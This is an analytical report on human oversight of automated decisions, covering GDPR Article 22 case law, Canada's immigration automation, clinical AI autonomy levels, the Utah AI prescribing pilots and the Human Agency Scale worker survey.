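The impact level grades the stakes of a decision and prescribes a human role, but it does not measure what people do. An assessment of software for study permit extensions, published by Canada's immigration department (IRCC) in November 2025, shows this. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a raw score of 58, a mitigation score of 69 out of 77 and an impact level of II. The mitigation score qualified the department for a deduction that lowers the raw score to 49.3, or about 29% of the current maximum.

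The software uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to approve the eligibility of routine applicants. It cannot refuse anyone, and it sends every file it cannot approve to an officer. An officer also checks each applicant's admissibility, including criminal records and security, and makes the final decision.

Under the rule for Level II, the department could have left the officer out, as it does in some other programmes. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two in which software makes the final approval decision on some applications: emergency travel from Ukraine and electronic travel authorisations. Anyone who read the impact level as a rating of autonomy would therefore misjudge the study permit system.

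The officer who makes the final decision may not have checked the software's work. IRCC does not tell officers which rules the software uses or what its analysis found, so that they will not simply follow it. This is a sensible precaution for admissibility, which the software does not assess, but it makes mistakes about eligibility harder to find. The officer can overturn an eligibility approval if she finds something that contradicts it, but on a routine file her main task is to decide whether the applicant is admissible.

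### "Solely automated" decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as decisions that a contract requires or that the person has explicitly consented to. The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. A video service's suggestions of what to watch next usually do not have such an effect.

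This threshold gives organisations an incentive to add a person to the process, since a European bank that adds a loan officer may escape Article 22 altogether. Canada's directive does not create this incentive, because it still applies to a department that adds an officer. Regulators applying Article 22 therefore have to determine whether the person makes the decision or merely signs it.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU's privacy regulators had already adopted a similar test in their 2018 guidelines, which require the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

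Four factors recur in how regulators and courts apply these tests, and the bank's loan officer can illustrate them:

- *Authority*: she can grant a loan against the software's advice without needing a manager's permission or risking a penalty. Chambers, a legal directory, summarises the UK position as requiring that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect.
- *Competence*: she understands both lending and the software's typical mistakes. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act also requires overseers to have suitable training, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains.
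- *Time*: she has long enough to read the application. Someone with 30 seconds for each file can do little more than confirm the score.
- *Information*: she sees more than the score. Guidance that the Dutch privacy authority published in July 2025 tells assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

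The ICO gives a recruitment example that meets the requirement for human involvement. Software ranks candidates by their interview answers. A recruiter then reads all the scores and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and decides whom to reject. The same report cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and talent professionals in the UK, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

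### The SCHUFA, Uber and Ola rulings

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case (C-634/21) about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a low score.

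The court was concerned that applicants would have a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. They could demand an explanation from the lender, but the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency knew but would have had no duty under Article 22. The ruling therefore made the score's influence matter more than who formally refused the loan. A bank that buys its scores from an agency cannot establish that Article 22 does not apply just by showing that a loan officer signed the decision.

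When drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, courts in Amsterdam had to judge what employees contributed to the companies' decisions. In March 2021, the district court found that Ola's software made deductions from drivers' pay without any human intervention, so these decisions were solely automated. It found that Uber's decisions to remove drivers suspected of fraud were not solely automated. According to Uber, its software only flagged suspicious activity, employees then investigated, and two of them had to agree before a driver lost access to the app.

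The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the lower court's finding on Uber in April 2023. It held that the employees' role in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The lower court had accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees contributed to these decisions. The appeal court's approach is harder for companies to satisfy, but the lower court's would let any company pass the test by writing a good procedure.

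### Changes to the rules in 2026

The UK's new provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

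The change moves part of the human role from before the decision to after it. A bank may now let software refuse a loan, as long as an applicant who objects can reach a person. In this report's terms, the law puts less weight on the operation role and more on oversight. Access to a person helps only applicants who know they can object and have the time to do so.

On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which includes advice on how to tell whether the provisions apply to a decision. In its impact assessment for the draft, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

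The European Commission has proposed a similar relaxation of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states began to revise the package in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft of the first compromise text no longer included the change to Article 22. A compromise among member states is only one stage in making EU law, and the proposal alone did not change Article 22.

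Guidance for the EU's own institutions has become a little more like Canada's scale. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust processes where people's rights are at high risk and lighter ones elsewhere. It has no numbered levels, so each institution has to decide how much oversight is enough.

### What an override rate can reveal

A bank can document a person's presence with a signature, a training certificate and a job description. The person's influence is harder to document because it depends on how the bank would have decided without them, and the file contains only the decision it made. The EDPS (2025) lists several wrong assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means of overriding the system.

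An obvious measure of influence is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's advice. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she overrides by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The bank knows the rate but none of the three quantities on the right, so it cannot work out how well she reviews. Suppose three loan officers each handle 1,000 applications and override nine recommendations to grant or refuse a loan.

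| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, attentive officer | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Inaccurate software, officer who misses most errors | 100 | 9 | 91 |
| Inaccurate software, officer who overrides at random | 100 | 9 | About 107 |

All three officers have an override rate of 0.9%, but the first corrects nearly every mistake and the third makes the results worse. A rate of zero is just as ambiguous, because the software may have made no mistakes or the officer may approve everything. The same problem arises when clinicians approve an AI system's actions. A high rate doesn't prove good oversight either, since it can come from bad software or a prejudiced officer.

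The finding in the SCHUFA case that banks refused almost everyone with a low score could mean that nobody thought about the applications, or that people thought about them and agreed with the score. The court did not need to know which, because it was concerned with whether the applicant could challenge the score that in practice decided her case.

Override records still have some uses. A single override shows that the officer can depart from the advice in practice as well as on paper. If the bank assigns applications at random and one officer overrides 6% while her colleague overrides none, they are probably applying different standards, although the rates do not show which is right. A sudden fall in overrides after the bank doubles everyone's workload would be a reason to check whether officers still read the files.

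To learn whether a reviewer catches mistakes, the bank needs cases for which it knows the right answer. It could slip 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into her queue and count how many she corrects. It should stop these cases before they affect a real applicant. She may also be more careful if she suspects a test. The bank could also have her judge some applications before she sees the software's advice, to see how often the advice changes her mind. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions and logging overrides and the reasons for them.

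IRCC plans something similar for study permits, with regular audits that compare the software's eligibility findings with officers' decisions. The comparison will be informative if those officers assess eligibility without knowing the software's findings. The 2024 draft of Canada's directive would also have departments record complaints and unexpected effects alongside overrides, and use all three to correct problems. Complaints can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed, but only those that clients noticed and reported.

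### Arguments over oversight rules

The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the rules expect, because they defer to the software when it is wrong or override it when it is right. The rules then legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. This lets officials and vendors avoid the question of whether the agency should use the software at all, and the person who makes the final decision may take the blame.

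Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be responsible. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and give the public a chance to review the case. Canada's published assessments are a step in this direction, but answering a questionnaire about whether safeguards exist does not establish that they work.

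The first step of Green's argument has reasonable support, including the experiments in hiring and credit in which reviewers did not favour the fairer system's advice. It is weaker as a general claim, because reviewers' skill varies with the task, their training and the time they have. The second step depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would use the software anyway, dropping the reviewer takes away a safeguard, even if a poor one. If the promise of a reviewer makes the software politically acceptable, the rule does the damage Green describes.

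Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into this trap when they add a person to a system on the assumption that the person will make up for an algorithm's weakness. They overlook problems that arise only when people and software work together, such as a reviewer losing concentration because the software is usually right.

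They also describe nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human. A person may be there to correct errors, take responsibility, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down, or keep a job that software would otherwise replace. These roles need different conditions. An employee who corrects errors needs time and information, whereas one who explains a refusal to an upset applicant needs patience and may not need the power to change the outcome. An override rate can therefore help assess the first employee's work but not the second's.

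By this standard, Canada's 2023 rule that a person must make the final decision is incomplete, because it does not specify the role that person should serve. The 2024 draft is better, since a review for "accuracy and appropriateness" is clearly a corrective role. Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether people or algorithms should make any given decision. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and software, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where this has worked.

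There is a case for keeping the rules even if reviewers miss most mistakes. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, says that people should be able to ask for a timely human review of automated decisions that could significantly affect their rights, and that genuine oversight makes institutions more accountable. A reviewer who corrects few errors overall can still make a large difference to an applicant whose circumstances the software could not record.

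The Uber case supports this argument. Uber's procedure had not protected the drivers, but Article 22 gave them a way to challenge it, and Uber then had to explain to a court what its employees had contributed to the decisions. The drivers would have had less reason to ask about the employees' role, and Uber less reason to explain it, if the law had not distinguished solely automated decisions from those made by a person.

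## Clinical AI rated one action at a time

The Amsterdam courts looked at particular decisions, such as a deduction from a driver's pay, rather than rating Uber's or Ola's software as a whole. A recent scale for medicine similarly rates individual actions. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research on 24 November, proposes five levels for software that supports medical decisions. The article responds to software that can prepare orders, communicate with patients and start multistep procedures, which leaves clinics to decide how much authority to give it.

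The last column of the table applies each level to an imaginary patient whose blood pressure stays too high.

| Level | Name | What the software does for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Charts six months of readings |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a higher dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription and sends it once the doctor confirms |
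| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Raises the dose by itself, within limits the clinic has set |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure over months and changes the treatment as readings come in |

### The two boundaries that matter most

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the *action-enablement boundary*. At A1, the doctor reads the software's advice and writes the prescription herself. At A2, the software writes the prescription, and it goes out when she gives explicit, informed authorization for that patient. A2 adds risk because a wrong dose does harm if she merely fails to notice it, while at A1 she would have to copy it into the prescription herself.

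The step from A2 to A3 is the *delegation boundary*. From A3 onward, the software may act without anyone authorizing the particular case at the time. A standing instruction is not enough for A2. If a department head decides in January that the software may renew a drug for any patient with normal blood tests, a renewal in June is at A3, because nobody has considered that patient.

These boundaries match the steps from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 on the ten-level scale of 1978. The older scale divides the range above them more finely. On the new scale, software that gives a doctor an hour to veto a prescription and software that never reports what it prescribed could both be at A3, as long as they act within fixed limits.

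A2 is harder to reach than it looks because the authorization must be informed. A doctor who has ten seconds for each prescription explicitly authorizes every one but hardly knows what she is authorizing. The same problem arises in legal tests of meaningful review. On a strict reading, her clinic does not meet the condition for A2, because it has delegated the decision to the software without acknowledging it.

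### Several levels in one product

Each rating applies to a task paired with an action in the workflow of the clinic that uses the software. This is more specific than rating by function, because actions within one function can have different levels. For instance, selecting a treatment could be rated A3 for a skin cream and A1 for a tablet.

Other medical writers have reached the same conclusion from practical examples. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, on software for kidney care, calls for explicit thresholds that separate actions the software may take automatically, such as watching laboratory values and spotting missing tests, from those a clinician must confirm and those the software must escalate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting orders for approval from placing them, and recommends putting human oversight before irreversible actions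 instead of adding a nominal review at the end.

Because the rated unit includes the workflow, identical software can have different levels in two clinics. This differs greatly from the driving levels, which depend on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do. If a doctor has to confirm every action of a medical prototype, Liu and Liu's scale puts those actions at A2, whatever the manufacturer hopes for later. Patients can learn more from this approach about who is deciding today, but raters have more work because they can't rely on a product brochure to find out how a clinic uses the product.

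Rating by action has other drawbacks. A hospital with software that performs 40 kinds of action needs 40 ratings, and they may not show which of two products is more autonomous overall. Separate ratings also may not reveal problems that arise when systems interact, although Liu and Liu propose controls for such systems. For example, one program might select the patients who need a drug while another prepares the prescriptions, so that a doctor confirms the result without seeing which patients the first program left out.

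The level also doesn't show how much is at stake. Sending an appointment reminder and raising a dose are both A3 if the software does them without confirmation. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* gives a similar pair of examples from medical research: an internal administrative summary and an explanation of consent for participants. It treats autonomy and impact as separate axes and recommends the strictest checks where impact is high, or where software acts almost alone on matters such as patient safety. Canada's impact levels cover the impact axis, which the A levels omit.

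Liu and Liu work through documented systems and hypothetical cases to show how a rater would reason, but they leave it to others to test whether raters agree. The experiments on classifying AI systems suggest where disagreement is likely. Two raters can check whether a prescription can go out without a doctor's confirmation. The difference between information and advice is less clear, and it resembles the distinction between flagging and predicting that confused CSET's respondents. Raters may therefore agree more at the two main boundaries than between A0 and A1.

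### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah on 5 October 2026 in which software issues initial prescriptions for acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients give basic health information and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The software maps the skin and recommends a treatment, and the patients then check in every week. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot admits only adults and excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The software can choose only from preapproved treatments.

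The physicians' work shrinks in three stages:

| | Approval stage | Daily-review stage | Weekly-sample stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | First 100 | About 500 | Later patients |
| Physician's work | Approves each prescription before it goes out | Reviews prescriptions each day, after the software has issued them | Reviews a sample each week |
| Level for issuing a prescription | A2 | A3 | A3 |

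Other actions in the same app have their own levels. Mapping the skin is at A0 if the software only displays the result. Nolla's clinicians handle any drug that isn't topical, so the software is at A1 at most for those drugs. Patients who do not improve move on to a clinician. If the software makes that referral by itself, it is at A3 for that action, even though the referral brings in a person.

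The two later stages get the same level because no physician authorizes a prescription before the software issues it. By Baum and Laux's test, the physician is a gate in the approval stage but neither a gate nor a switch in the later stages, where she sees the prescription too late to block it.

Her work in those two stages is still very different. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Suppose the software issues 300 prescriptions a week and a physician would have changed 4% of them, or 12. If she reviews all of each day's prescriptions, she can find each of the 12 within about a day, when the patient has barely started treatment. If she reviews 10% once a week, she will see about one of the 12.

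Nolla's sample may be larger or smaller than the roughly 10% used in an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians in that pilot first had to verify 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic therefore has to earn its authority separately for each class, which is closer to rating by action than a single count of patients would be.

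Sampling is better at finding faults that recur. If a fault affects *k* prescriptions in a week, a 10% sample has a chance of about 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> of including at least one of them. The chance is 10% for a single bad prescription and about 90% for a fault that affects 22. Nolla can therefore use weekly samples to detect a widespread problem in its software, but they offer an individual patient little protection.

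### What the additional descriptors record

Liu and Liu add three descriptors to each level: decision influence, temporal reach and scope adaptability. Roughly, these cover how much the software's output shapes the decision, how far its actions extend over time, and whether it can change the range of what it does.

The descriptors would separate some systems that share a level. A single prescription and a year of automatic refills can both be at A3, but the refills have a longer temporal reach. The descriptors do not seem to separate Nolla's later stages, because they describe the software's part and only the physician's part changes. In both stages, the software's choice determines what the patient receives, the course of treatment is equally long, and the list of treatments is fixed.

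Liu and Liu want two documents to accompany the levels, and that change would have to appear in both. An *automation scope of practice* records what the software may do and under which conditions. An *autonomy safety case* links that authority to evidence from where the software is used and to the remaining risks. A rule that a physician reviews every prescription within a day would belong in the scope of practice, and the rating "A3" alone would not show whether such a rule existed.

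Utah already has something like a scope of practice for Nolla. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must follow the methods and safety protocol in its proposal, and all parties must approve any amendment in writing. Nolla may not use its exemption for services outside the proposal or disclaim liability for harm caused by the software's output. Under the agreement, the state does not endorse the technology. The agreement also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the questions of whether the software is a medical device and whether only licensed people may prescribe.

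The evidence for a safety case is harder to judge. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would make none in 100 cases about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05). Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, points to more than 10,000 cases the company tested beforehand. Those could support a much stronger conclusion if the patients were similar and the clinicians chose a treatment before they saw the software's choice.

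Nolla reports to the state every month. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said the reports include, for example, the number of patients and any observed outcomes. Physicians' changes during the approval stage would be especially useful to include, since they show what the software would have prescribed on its own. Liu and Liu also want clinics to withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it fail. For Nolla, a downgrade could mean a return from A3 to A2, with a physician approving each prescription again.

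### A coarser scale for medical agents

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses only three levels. The survey covers research up to June 2026 and deals mainly with agents that work with medical images.

1. *Assisted*: the agent answers questions, suggests findings or fills in report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision.
2. *Cooperative*: the agent breaks a task into steps and calls on other software by itself, but a clinician reviews its output before any clinical action.
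3. *Fully autonomous*: the agent runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and calls on a person only for exceptions.

A clinician approves the outcome at both of the lower levels, which differ in how much initiative the agent takes. At the top level, the agent handles the entire workflow and the clinician no longer approves the outcome. Software that performs one narrow action without approval, such as renewing a prescription, therefore has no obvious place on the scale.

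Nolla's approval stage fits the cooperative level reasonably well, but its later stages don't fit because no clinician reviews a prescription before it takes effect. They resemble full autonomy for one mild condition, since the software handles everything from the photographs to the prescription and clinicians take the exceptions. But Zhu and colleagues wrote that no current system fully reached that level, and they had much broader work in mind than choosing a cream from a list. Liu and Liu avoid this problem by basing the level on authority and describing scope separately. The three levels still work for sorting a large research literature, where papers may not specify who approves what.

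### Levels for surgical robots

Medicine had autonomy levels for robots before it had them for AI agents. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records, found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and rated them on a five-level scale. Forty-two were at Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control. Four were at Level 2, where the robot can perform a specific task once the surgeon starts it, and three were at Level 3, where the robot can also propose a plan for the surgeon to approve.

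The FDA recognized only two of the 49 robots as having machine-learning functions, although marketing materials claimed them for more. A rater who relied on the marketing could therefore count more robots as having these functions than one who relied on the FDA.

The review gave each robot one level, and some later work has moved away from that. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues that a single label can hide differences in oversight and recommends reporting four things about a clinical robot: what the machine can sense, plan and do; what its AI can recommend; how far the workflow can continue without a person's input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

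Single scales have continued to spread as well. Zhu and colleagues drew on the surgical levels for their own, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* proposes levels from 0 to 5. The dental scale still needs empirical validation, and its third level shows how little the numbers have in common:

| Scale | What happens at the level numbered 3 |
|---|---|
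| Surgical robots | The robot proposes a plan, and the surgeon approves it |
| Dental AI | The software moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions |
| Liu and Liu | The software acts within set limits, without approval of each case |
| Zhu and colleagues | The agent runs the whole workflow and calls on people for exceptions |

A surgeon used to the robot scale would expect to approve the plan at Level 3, but software that waits for her approval is only at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale.

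## The Human Agency Scale and what workers want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades work by how much human involvement it needs, whereas the medical scales classify software by what it may do without a clinician. Its Human Agency Scale has five levels, numbered from least human involvement to most, the reverse of most automation scales.

| Level | Definition | Matching survey answer |
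|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent does the whole task by itself | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best | Limited collaboration |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Moderate collaboration |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully | Considerable collaboration |
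| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration |

Shao and colleagues call the driving levels "AI-first" because those levels start from the machine. They wanted a scale to help developers decide what kind of agent a task calls for. At H1, an agent has to work reliably without supervision, while at H3 it also has to communicate and coordinate with a partner. They associate H1 and H2 with automation, and H3 to H5 with *augmentation*, in which AI helps people do their work. They do not consider higher levels inherently better.

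Each rating applies to one task within an occupation, such as scheduling appointments as a tax preparer. "The human" is the worker who does that task now, so the scale covers the operation role but not the people who build the agent.

### A survey of 1,500 workers and 52 experts

The tasks came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. Shao and colleagues used a language model to pick out work that people can do on a computer and kept tasks that workers do more than once a month. This left 2,131 tasks. Between January and May 2025, they recruited 1,676 workers, most through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, and the rest through the freelance marketplace Upwork, LinkedIn and flyers. After they removed occupations with fewer than ten participants, they had 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

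Each worker described their job in a recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done before. For each task, workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do it if the system could do all of it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). They also rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively" if AI assisted, choosing from five answers that correspond to levels H1 to H5.

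The 52 AI experts were 25 doctoral students, six postdoctoral researchers, six professors and 15 people from industry. They judged what the AI of the time could do and how much human involvement it required. At least two of them rated each task, and further reviews kept the standard deviation of each task's ratings to 1 or less. Shao and colleagues averaged the workers' answers about wanting automation, but used a majority vote to set each group's level on the scale for a task.

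One O*NET task for credit analysts is to judge a loan's risk from credit data and financial statements. The paper gives both groups' levels for some occupations but not for individual tasks, so the ratings here are invented.

| Raters | Ratings | Level by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Seven credit analysts | H2, H3, H4, H4, H4, H4, H5 | H4 |
| Three AI experts | H2, H2, H3 | H2 |

The task would count as one where workers wanted two levels more involvement than experts thought necessary. But if one of the four analysts at H4 had chosen H3, no level would have had a majority, and the paper gives no rule for that case. Two experts who choose neighbouring levels also have no majority.

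### Where workers and experts differed

H3 was the most common worker level in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2%. Stanford HAI's news article on the study, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents this as the share of respondents who want an equal partnership. But the figure is a share of occupations, each classified by the most common level among its tasks, and many workers in an H3 occupation may have chosen a different level.

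| Workers' level compared with the experts' | Share of the 844 tasks |
|---|---|
| Higher | 47.5% |
| The same | 26.9% |
| Lower | 25.6% |

Agreement on 26.9% of tasks is low, since the two groups would have matched on 20% if both had picked levels evenly at random. When they differed, the workers' level was higher about 65% of the time. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers were two levels above the experts on 16.4% of tasks.

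Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. Experts mostly chose H5 for mathematicians and aerospace engineers, and H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. To find the occupations with the largest disagreements, Shao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions:

divergence = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

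Here *p* and *q* are the shares of an occupation's tasks that workers and experts put at a given level, *m* is the mean of the two, and the sums run over the five levels. The paper also calls its measure a distance, which is the square root of this quantity and ranks occupations in the same order. These are six of the ten occupations with the highest scores:

| Occupation | Workers' most common level | Experts' most common level | Score |
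|---|---|---|---|
| Power distributors and dispatchers | H4 | H3 | 0.830 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 | 0.675 |
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 | 0.569 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 | 0.569 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 | 0.538 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 | 0.525 |

The formula ignores the order of the levels. If workers put every task at H4, the score is the same whether experts put every task at H3 or at H1. Financial examiners and public relations specialists therefore have equal scores, although the workers' most common level is three above the experts' for the examiners and one below it for the specialists. The disagreement about financial examiners is more striking, because the workers think their work mostly needs a person and the experts think it mostly doesn't.

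Workers separately rated how much they wanted each task automated, and their average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. Tax preparers gave appointment scheduling the maximum of 5.00, while editors gave writing text 1.60. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers' ratings correlated only weakly with experts' ratings of what AI could automate (rank correlation 0.17).

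### Whether the answers express a wish or a need

Workers rated how much collaboration a task would need, after answering four questions about the task's demands, such as expertise and dealing with uncertainty. Shao and colleagues call these ratings the workers' "desired" level, but a credit analyst who would happily give up risk assessments could still answer H4 because she thinks the software would get them wrong.

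Later researchers have interpreted the answers either as the human involvement workers want or as the involvement a task requires. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats them as the involvement workers would like to keep. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, put the question to 202 workers, covering 171 tasks, and describe the answers as desired levels. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, report the same numbers of workers and tasks but interpret the answers as the human agency a task requires.

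The second reading fits the wording better, but the results of Ghia and colleagues show why the two are hard to separate. When workers rated a task one standard deviation more pointless, their wish to automate it rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and the collaboration they thought it needed fell by 0.22. Pointless tasks may need less human judgement, but workers may also understate the need for people in tasks they want to get rid of. Workers who fear losing their jobs have a reason to exaggerate that need, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such fears could keep some from answering honestly.

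The main result could therefore mean that workers want to keep work that AI can do without them, or that they disagree with the experts about whether it can. Better software could settle that disagreement, but it wouldn't address a wish to keep the work. A survey could distinguish the two explanations by asking workers how much they would want to do if the result were equally good without them.

Neither group's answers record who does the work today, so there are three kinds of involvement to distinguish:

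| Kind | For the credit analyst | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Desired | How much of the assessment she wants to do | Ask her, holding the quality of the result fixed |
| Necessary | How much she must do for the result to be good enough | Compare results with and without her |
| Actual | How much she does now | Observe her work or examine records of it |

What a worker wants, what software can do, and what the employer does can all differ for the same task. For example, a bank employee may want to keep interviewing applicants, even though software can assess them equally well without interviews and the bank has already abolished interviews.

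### Levels that do not exclude each other

The scale also uses different criteria for different levels. H3 is based on performance, since the person and agent must do better together than either would alone. H4 and H5 are based on whether the agent fails without a person. The survey's answers add a third criterion, the amount of collaboration.

One task can meet several of these definitions at once. Shao and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which people and agents working together sometimes outperformed agents that could complete the task alone. Such a task fits both H1, because the agent can do it alone, and H3, because the pair does better. If the agent fails without help and the person does worse without the agent, the task can fit both H3 and H4.

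The necessity and the amount of human involvement can also suggest different levels. Suppose the law lets software prepare a loan decision but requires a person to make it. That person's part is essential, which suggests H4 or H5, but it may take a minute, which suggests H2. Two raters could agree on every fact about this task and still choose levels two or three steps apart.

Establishing that a task is H3 requires comparing the person, the agent and the pair, which can't be done by inspecting the task. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, makes part of this comparison possible. It turns the five levels into settings that determine when the agent may contact the person and which decisions the person controls, so researchers can run the same task at each setting and compare the results. *HAS-Bench* renames the levels A1 to A5 and uses A1 for full automation, which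 is easy to confuse with Liu and Liu's medical scale, where A1 means software that only gives advice.

### How far the raters agreed

Krippendorff's alpha for the experts' levels was 0.511, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This may overstate their agreement if Shao and colleagues calculated it after the further reviews, which removed the largest disagreements.

The paper reports no agreement statistic for the workers' levels. For the question about wanting automation, it uses a model that adjusts for workers' backgrounds and attitudes and splits the remaining variation in answers into differences between tasks (variance 0.066) and everything else (1.254). Tasks therefore accounted for 5% of the remaining variation. Two workers who rated the same task gave answers hardly more alike than two who rated different tasks.

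Averaging several workers' ratings of a task improves reliability, but the survey collected at most about eight ratings per task on average. The reliability of an average of *n* ratings is *n*ρ/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of variation due to the tasks. With ρ = 0.05, eight ratings give a reliability of about 0.30. Reaching 0.80, a common target, would take 76 workers per task.

Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with a stronger signal, and the share rose to about 40%. But they had selected these tasks partly because workers agreed about them, which almost guarantees a higher figure. Ranjit and colleagues report better agreement in their worker survey, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.634, but that average covers dozens of questions, and they don't report a separate figure for the Human Agency Scale. Until someone measures agreement on that scale alone,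 the level of any single task deserves less trust than patterns across hundreds of tasks.

### Ratings that depend on the AI of early 2025

The experts rated what AI could do in early 2025. One mathematician in the survey called AI "useless at this moment", and experts rated most of the mathematicians' tasks H5. AI has since become far more capable in mathematics, so those ratings are out of date. Shao and colleagues expected this and recommended repeating the survey.

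As AI improves, the gap between workers' and experts' ratings changes even if workers want the same things as before. Suppose the experts rated every task again and moved each one down a level, except those already at H1. Workers' ratings would then be higher than the experts' on up to 74.4% of tasks, up from 47.5%, because most of the tasks on which the groups had agreed would be added. This increase would come from the change in technology and wouldn't mean that workers had become more resistant to AI.

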